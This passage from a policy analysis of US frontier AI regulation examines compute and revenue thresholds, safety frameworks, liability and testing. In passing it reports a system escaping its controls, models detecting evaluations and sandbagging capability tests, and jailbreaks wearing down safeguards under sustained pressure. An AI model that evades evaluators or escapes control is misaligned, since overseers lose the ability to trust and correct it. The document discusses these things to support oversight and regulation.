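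The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends policies that produce evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". These include public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful events. It also advises policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. Three months later, SB 53 adopted most of these policies but did not require outside evaluation.

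The paper bases its support for outside checks largely on history. From the 1960s to the 1980s, energy companies modelled global warming well (ExxonMobil's projections were 63% to 83% accurate) while their public statements stressed doubt. The paper does not claim that AI developers have the same motives. Its choice of cases is a weakness, though. The warnings proved right in all three fields it covers (energy, tobacco and early internet security), so these cases cannot show how often governments act on warnings that prove wrong.

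### The liability and insurance alternative

Supporters of liability can accept the calculation above and try to fix the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, meaning that the developer alone would pay, even without proof of fault, up to a cap. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

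In Shavell's 1986 model, a fully insured company takes the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful it is and set the premium accordingly. If they cannot, insurance may make it less careful. Insurers would therefore need good evaluations, just as regulators do. The law would also have to require full cover, because a developer would have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In the example above, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Even with compulsory insurance, losses above the cap would still give the developer no reason to take care.

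Shavell (2005) considers a minimum asset requirement, which would keep companies out of a dangerous activity unless they could pay for the harm it might cause. For a $1 trillion loss, that would exclude almost every company. Like compulsory insurance, the requirement would apply before any harm occurred, so both are forms of advance oversight.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the harsher approach of strict criminal liability for developers whose AI agents endanger society, similar to the offences for chemical pollution. It also raises the objection that researchers are already trying to make models safe and still cannot prevent every *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). Penalties cannot give developers a technique that does not yet exist, although they might deter a company from releasing the model.

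Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, so it can help to set standards in advance and reduce or sometimes eliminate penalties for companies that meet them. This gives developers a reason to want regulation. Reducing penalties this way would serve the public poorly while the standards are immature, because a company could escape liability by meeting a weak one.

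### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They doubt that anyone can determine a model's risks before release, because harm depends on context. For example, a model has no way to determine whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences where attacks happen, with email filters, faster software fixes and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. They call this *resilience*, meaning preparing society to limit the damage from shocks wherever they come from.

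They object strongly to licensing and other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, and if everyone depends on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect everyone. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an "extraordinary" measure: it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these marks a measure has, the more justification it needs. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption, later abandoned, which would have held back online banking and commerce. The California report's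 cases include no false alarm of this kind.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act clearly has the first two features in Narayanan and Kapoor's test. It has the third only weakly, because Congress would have created the power and the developer would get a hearing. A duty to publish a safety framework hardly restricts anyone. They support transparency requirements, reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection, so their objection applies much more to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

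Resilience and early oversight can also support each other. Anderljung and colleagues themselves call for DNA suppliers to screen orders. Kapoor and Narayanan say that evaluations before release could give defenders more time, but that open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A few months would be enough for a power company to fix known software flaws, but probably not for a country to prepare for a new pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and that American government is bad at providing them. If government fails to provide them, the case for restricting developers becomes stronger.

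### Are the risks speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may really be zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They consider catastrophic *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, speculative in this sense. They do not consider bioterrorism speculative, and they call the risk of bioweapons "real", though they deny that it is specifically an AI risk.

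On this definition, calling a risk speculative is a good argument for evaluations and reports rather than a ban, since astronomers could dismiss the asteroid only because they had telescopes pointed at it. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it is observed. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a reassuring result may be wrong.

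Developers' findings have made it harder to dismiss these capabilities as hypothetical. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its risk as "medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy, and that April it said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. By June 2026, in the blueprint that Khan analyses, the company wrote that AI systems were "beginning to demonstrate abilities" that raised concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and autonomy. It also reported early signs of AI speeding up AI development. The next month, one of OpenAI's systems escaped its controls and did things that would have been crimes if a human had done them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

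These reports strengthen the first premise, that a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe, but they do not show how likely one is, because an attacker would still need materials, skill and a badly defended target. They also come from companies with an interest in how governments respond. Khan observes that treating frontier AI as a matter of national security makes the leading developers "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties". This interest is a reason for someone outside the companies to check the findings, including the alarming ones.

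## Which developers and models are covered

Most American frontier AI laws and bills use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to decide whether a company has any duties, and the company's finances to decide how many. Both tests miss some developers that the sponsors would probably want to regulate.

### Counting operations

Estimates of training compute usually start from the formula C = 6ND, which Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in the training data. Active parameters are those the model uses to process any one token, since many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The 6 comes from two operations per active parameter to process each token (a multiplication and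 an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

A model with 1 trillion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes:

C = 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, 10% below the threshold of 10^26. Developers usually then put a model through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to good results. If this stage takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model passes the threshold halfway through the stage. It then becomes a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, because section 2(12) counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original training run. California's SB 53 counts them too.

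The bill leaves open some questions about how to count operations. It treats all integer and floating-point operations alike, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic, which is cheaper per operation. But it does not mention the computing used to generate artificial training data with another model, which the recitals of the EU AI Act count. The bill is also vague about timing. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but a model meets the definition only after its training has used more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 avoids this problem by also counting the computing power that a developer intends to use.

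Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that "only a handful" of models were above the threshold in July 2026. It cited projections from unnamed analysts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm reads all three state laws as applying to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based.

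### Revenue and spending

In the three states, a frontier developer of any size must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, most importantly the safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue unrelated to AI. Utah's failed HB 286 used the same two thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast.

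The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed applied to models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor's amendments later replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. They kept an exemption for accredited universities doing academic research, which California does not have.

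The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would have put a revenue threshold into the definition of a frontier developer itself, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act dropped that idea. Any company that trains a frontier model has some duties under it, and two higher tiers have more:

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
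|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier. It includes its affiliates' figures and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. Large developers need a safety framework and a compliance audit, and very large ones must also hire an independent verification organization. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin defended the tiers, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The bill's definition of AI spending includes training, security and evaluation, but does not list the cost of running finished models for customers.

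Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover a company that trains very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. The FRONTIER Act uses "and" instead of "or", so a company would have to meet both the revenue and the research conditions.

The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A fixed dollar figure allows more computing each year as chips get cheaper. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rented for $2 an hour and never sat idle, 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million. At that rate, a developer could train a model with 1.7 × 10^26 operations, well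 over the states' threshold, and spend less than $100 million.

### Three invented companies

The differences between these tests matter most for unusual companies. Consider three, with chips at the same price:

- A *laboratory* that has spent $2 billion a year for three years and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It has no product and no revenue.
- A *cloud company* that earns $200 billion a year, mostly by renting out servers. It spends $5 billion a year on AI development and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which brings in only $200 million a year.
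- A *distiller* that earns $700 million a year from AI and spends $400 million a year on developing it. *Distillation* means training a model to imitate another, usually larger, one. This company trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens, many of them written by a competitor's frontier model. By the formula, that took 3 × 10^24 operations.

| Test | Laboratory | Cloud company | Distiller |
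|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Lighter duties | Full duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Lighter duties | Top tier | No duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Full duties, through spending | Full duties, through spending | No duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No duties | No duties | No duties |

A laboratory that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act even if it spent $60 billion. One reason for a revenue condition is to spare companies that cannot afford the paperwork, but a company that spends $2 billion a year can afford to write a safety plan. Anthropic's proposal handles this case better because it covers developers that meet either a revenue condition or a spending condition.

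The Kill Switch Act does not cover the cloud company because so little of its income comes from its model. The company belongs in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but a drafting error might exclude it if it keeps its AI team in a subsidiary that it owns directly. Section 2(2) defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading the parent company's revenue would not count. The subsidiary's own revenue over three years is $600 million, which would make it a large developer rather than a very large one and exempt it from the requirement for independent verifiers. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control, and Congress could easily copy its wording.

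The distiller meets the revenue conditions in all four rows and the FRONTIER Act's spending condition for a large developer. It still has no duties because its model used only 3% of the compute threshold. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState.

### What compute misses

A distilled model can inherit much of a larger model's skill at a small fraction of the cost, because the larger model's developer has already paid for the discovery. Progress in training methods has a similar effect over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the central estimate still held, another developer could match the model from the earlier calculation,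 which the law covers at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, with 5.5 × 10^25 eight months later or about 1.4 × 10^25 after two years, and the law would not cover either of these later models.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Many models can solve harder problems if they write out more reasoning or make many attempts. The model with 1 trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 operations to generate each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^15 operations and a million tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^18. The longer run may be far more dangerous, but it doesn't change the model's training compute or legal status.

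The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Experts still disagree about how to test models that do exist. A developer could also make a model look weak on a capability test to avoid regulation, whereas invoices and server logs make a very large training run harder to hide. Compute works reasonably well as a first filter for deciding who must run tests, but it is much weaker as evidence that a model below the threshold is safe.

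### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating companies based on their own characteristics, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, regardless of the size of any one model.

They argue in part that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, because developers gain more from reinforcement learning and from computation at run time. They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves as a whole. Weak security exposes all of a company's models, along with research methods that a thief could use to build new ones. A company may also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Developers now change their models so often that it can be hard to say where one model ends and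 the next begins, but it is usually clear which company is responsible. Lau and colleagues write that Rep. Lori Trahan reportedly wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act. Such audits fit this reasoning because they concern a company's research process.

A spending threshold of $1 billion a year would again exempt the distiller, or any small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model, even though the model would be just as useful to a terrorist. It could also cover a company that builds no such model but spends $1 billion on self-driving cars or on choosing which advertisements to show. Companies might avoid the threshold by dividing themselves or reclassifying their costs, so the definition of an affiliate matters a great deal. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy had reservations about general thresholds based on the developer, and preferred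 training compute combined with other measures.

Existing laws already combine the two approaches, using the model to decide whether a company has duties and the company's finances to decide how many. The heavier duties apply only to developers that cross both thresholds, so they miss any developer that falls below either one. A law could instead cover any company that passes either a compute threshold or a high threshold for spending on general-purpose AI. This would cover a rich company that trains models with just under 10^26 operations, but it would still miss a small company that distills a dangerous model, because only testing the model itself could reveal the danger.

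### Internal use, modified models and open weights

The FRONTIER Act applies even to models that a developer never releases. Its definition of a foundation model includes one that a developer merely uses in commerce, and a large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The top tier's outside assessments also cover internal use.

Transparency reports are the exception, because a developer must produce one only when it deploys a model. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. Large developers must send the government confidential reports on internal use, but the hypothetical laboratory is not a large developer. If it kept its model in-house, it would not have to produce a safety framework, a transparency report or a report on internal use. It would have to report critical safety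 incidents, and it could receive an emergency order, but the government might have little warning that one was necessary. A company that hopes to automate AI research before it sells anything would be in much the same position.

A deployed model needs a new transparency report after a *substantial modification*. Crowell & Moring point out that the Illinois law does not define "substantial". The FRONTIER Act defines the term as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include adding a feature or releasing the weights. The government would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

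The bill is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The modified model is above the threshold if the original training run counts. But the bill defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with that much computing power, which the start-up never had. Excluding the start-up is more sensible, since counting the original run would turn hobbyists into frontier developers. The European Commission's guidelines apply a rough rule that whoever modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

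The July bill does not exempt open models as such, so a company that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has the same duties as one that keeps them secret. In a FAQ on the June draft, however, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described transparency reporting "at the frontier level" as exempting open-source developers and start-ups.

The bill covers modified versions of a model only through emergency orders. Unless an order provides otherwise, it extends to fine-tuned and compressed versions, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This could include a distilled model far below the compute threshold. But an order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would probably not bind an unconnected company that had downloaded the weights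 or distilled the model without the developer's help.

### Who may change a threshold

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes this limit. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

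That restriction fits badly with the rest of the section. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best separates developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from other developers, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances mostly make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If testers found that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass a new law before the act covered that model.

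There are reasons to allow increases. If the projection of more than 200 models by 2030 is right, a fixed threshold would eventually cover many developers far behind the leaders. Inflation would also slowly lower the revenue and spending thresholds in real terms. Congress may also not want an agency to extend its own powers, including orders backed by criminal penalties, to companies that the law did not originally cover. That concern would justify more safeguards on reductions, such as a longer delay or a vote in Congress, but would hardly justify banning them completely.

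States might not be able to regulate models below the federal threshold either. The July bill's preemption section refers to any "AI model", which suggests it would block state rules for them. But it mostly bars rules about "catastrophic risks", a term the bill ties to frontier models, so a state could argue that it may still regulate smaller models. Trahan's proposed federal floor would probably make this question less important.

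Other governments have kept more room to adjust. The European Commission may raise or lower the EU's compute threshold and may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model poses no such risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing sets no numerical threshold and leaves the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. That discretion works for a voluntary programme, but a company facing fines needs to know in advance whether the law applies to it.

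A threshold could also rise with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would instead capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but a model that could help make a weapon might fall below the threshold when a competitor trains a larger one, even though it is no safer than before.

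## Safety frameworks and tests of dangerous capabilities

Under all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The laws list the topics the framework must cover but mostly let the developer decide how strict it will be.

### What the statutes ask for

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a framework that covers all of a developer's frontier models. The framework must explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, and uses the results to decide on release and internal use. It must also cover outside assessment, security for model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the internal rules for making sure staff follow the framework.

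New York's list is nearly the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but it also requires developers to explain how they apply safeguards before release or extensive internal use. The federal list has no separate item for this. It mentions reviewing "such mitigation" before a release decision without first specifying the mitigation. This is probably a drafting error, because the bill defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. The Illinois duty, which begins in 2028, closely follows California's and New York's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

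These laws turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade such plans, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, and another 13 companies had signalled that they would do so by February 2025. But six of the companies that promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not published one when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field.

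### A biological weapons threshold, step by step

A developer may worry that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Stelling and colleagues would have the developer first set a *risk tolerance*, the highest probability and severity of harm that it will accept. For example, it might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Most of their criteria come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

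Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the developer needs a measurable substitute. It could choose harmless tasks that call for similar skills, and set the threshold at the point where a model makes people with a biology degree twice as likely to complete them. It should also decide now which safeguards a model above the threshold will need.

To test a model, specialists first ask it difficult questions, which is cheap and quick. If it does well, the developer runs an *uplift trial*, in which one group works with the model and another has only the internet. In a hypothetical trial, 14 of 40 people succeed with the model, against 8 of 40 without it. That is 1.75 times as many, just below the threshold. But with groups this small, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.7 times, so the model might be useless to an attacker or might be well over the threshold.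 If the framework has no rule for inconclusive results, the developer can report that its model did not reach the threshold.

**Choosing safeguards.** If the model crosses the threshold in a larger trial, the developer needs *containment measures*, which stop thieves from copying the weights, and *deployment measures*, such as filters that block dangerous answers and monitoring that detects suspicious accounts. The framework should specify how well these measures must work. For example, it could require the filters to withstand 1,000 hours of attempts by hired experts to get past them. A short test could be misleading. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports.

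**Deciding on release and internal use.** The developer compares the remaining risk with the level it will accept. It may release the model to everyone, offer the full version only to vetted biologists, or keep it for internal use. Internal use also has risks, because staff may work with a version that has no filters. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company's leaders can decide without the group.

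The same model can become more dangerous after release as users find new jailbreaks or connect it to better tools, so the developer has to repeat its tests. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues reviewed, only Anthropic tied its testing schedule to both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Seven made little or no commitment to a regular one.

### How a developer can lower its own standard

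The developer in this example could have set its threshold at three times as likely instead of twice. Every later step would then follow the plan, and a compliance audit would find nothing wrong. The developer could also change the number after seeing the results.

The draft safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed them because of the results.

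The best-known retreat is Anthropic's. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, under which it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, urges Anthropic to reverse this "walk-back". It finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

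Anthropic's change has a serious argument behind it. A company that stops alone may hand its lead to a less careful rival, so the public would lose the safer developer and still face the danger. But if every company makes its pause depend on what the others do, none will stop first. Thresholds have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. If no company can be strict alone without losing ground to rivals, a rule that binds all of them would help more than one that holds each to its own plan.

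Existing law would not have prevented the change. California's SB 53, already in force in February 2026, lets a developer alter its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act take the same approach. Requiring a justification is still useful, because Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. But the justification comes after the change, and no official has to accept it.

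The pledge may also have been outside the law's scope. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. If the compliance framework is the document Anthropic must legally follow, as its title suggests, the company could drop promises from its voluntary policy without amending that framework.

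Requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks, without setting a minimum standard, also rewards vagueness. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for violating a framework. A violation is easier to establish if a developer promised filters able to withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack than if it promised "appropriate safeguards", so developers that write specific frameworks, which are more useful, face a greater risk of fines.

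### Minimum standards set by a regulator

Section 3(b) of the FRONTIER Act would deal with part of this problem. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. Developers would not need a framework until a year after enactment, so they would have about six months to adapt to the rules.

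A developer could still weaken its plan, but only down to the minimum. The protection this gives would depend on the Under Secretary, because the bill only requires the regulations to "address" each listed topic. A regulation requiring that thresholds be "clearly described" would satisfy the bill, and so would one requiring every developer to test for the same level of biological uplift. In New York, the Department of Financial Services might use its rule-making power to add detail to the state's framework duty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the agency responsible for California's law has no comparable power.

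The EU Code of Practice describes what a plan must contain in more detail than the American statutes do. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code asks them to define measurable levels of risk in advance and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signatories still set most of the levels themselves, so the code makes lax standards easier to see but does not rule them out. A developer may also decline to sign and show compliance in another way.

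### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, 780 judgements in all. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- *risk identification*: does the company look for known and unknown dangers, and work out how they could lead to harm?
- *risk analysis and evaluation*: does it set a risk tolerance and measurable thresholds?
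- *risk treatment*: does it specify safeguards in advance and check that they work?
- *risk governance*: does it say who decides, who may object and who checks?

A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it fully meets. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

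The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index has a wider scope. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. They used evidence up to June 3, 2026, so their grades reflect Anthropic's new policy, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
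|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework published | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework published | D- |
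| DeepSeek | No framework published | F |
| Mistral | No framework published | F |

Both assessments scored Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but they differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for describing concrete scenarios in which a model leads to disaster, and marked Google DeepMind down for wording that left the company more discretion.

The low percentages need careful interpretation because the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues compare a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades. They score only what a document promises, so a company loses marks for leaving good practices unpublished but not for breaking its promises. A threshold set far too high could still earn a good score. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish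 the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42 was treated generously.

The index has weaknesses. The panellists chose how to weight each indicator, and in other parts of the index companies get credit for answering the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, objected that the index does not suit its way of developing AI.

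A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues call this score the *peer ceiling*, and it may be the most useful figure for a legislator. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Only G42 had a formal management committee for AI risk, and seven of the twelve companies said nothing about internal audit. Other industries have long had such committees and audits, so a law could require them without waiting for better science.

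Setting thresholds is harder. The ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is only 39%, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Yet the rest of a framework depends on its thresholds. A statute requiring measurable thresholds would demand more than any of these companies had published.

Legal deadlines seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

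### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of the tests themselves. They have the best access, including to the weights, the training data and versions of the model without safeguards, and they have the strongest interest in a reassuring result.

Testers' access to a model determines what they can learn about it. With the public version, they can check whether its filters work. To learn whether the model could help with a biological weapon if someone removed the filters, they need an unfiltered version and preferably the ability to train it further. They may also need to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which can show that it has recognised a test.

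A contractor's contract determines how much access it gets and for how long. The statutes do little to improve its position. The FRONTIER Act requires a framework to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess its risks and safeguards, but this requirement does not specify how much access or time the third party should get. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without interference. Some developers are now offering more. *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI will allow "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

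The federal government tests models through CAISI, under agreements with developers. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release. CAISI has an advantage over a contractor because government experts can draw on classified knowledge of weapons, but developers can refuse or limit access to their models.

In practice, developers may find it hard to refuse the government access to their models. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model. A developer that has just seen a competitor's model suspended has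 a strong reason to cooperate. But this access depends on how willing an administration is to apply pressure, and no statute specifies what the developer must hand over.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing compulsory. According to Biometric Update, the Department of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme, and developers would have to supply code, training data, model weights and design details on request. Testers would try to break the safeguards with techniques at least as strong as those they expect from real attackers. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without complying, would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill makes release conditional on taking part, so a developer that cooperated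 fully could apparently release a model even after an alarming report.

| Tester | Source of access | What the tester gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own model | Everything | Profits from a reassuring result |
| Contractor | Contract | Whatever the developer grants | Depends on the developer for access and often for payment |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreement | Negotiated access, often before release | Developer can refuse or limit it |
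| Department of Energy, under the bill | Federal law | Code, training data, weights and design details on request | Not enacted; creates another place from which to steal weights |
| Outsider such as Gray Swan | Public availability | The released model | Usually cannot test before release |

Compulsory access is the only arrangement in the table that gives an outsider nearly the same view of a model as the developer has, without the developer's consent. But it would put copies of the most dangerous models on government computers as well as the developer's own, and a thief could steal a model by breaking into either. Congress could reduce this risk by letting officials test the weights on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach with compliance auditors, who would have a right of access to records, staff and systems but might have to review them on site.

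### What tests can establish in 2026

A positive test result can be strong evidence that a system has a dangerous capability. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, at a cost as low as $50 per run.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how hard the testers tried. If a certain kind of prompt gets past a model's biological safeguards once in every 500 attempts, testers who make 300 attempts have a 55% chance of seeing no failure, while criminals who make 2,000 attempts have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. When testers see no failure in 300 attempts, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1% for attempts like theirs, and a new kind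 of attack could work far more often.

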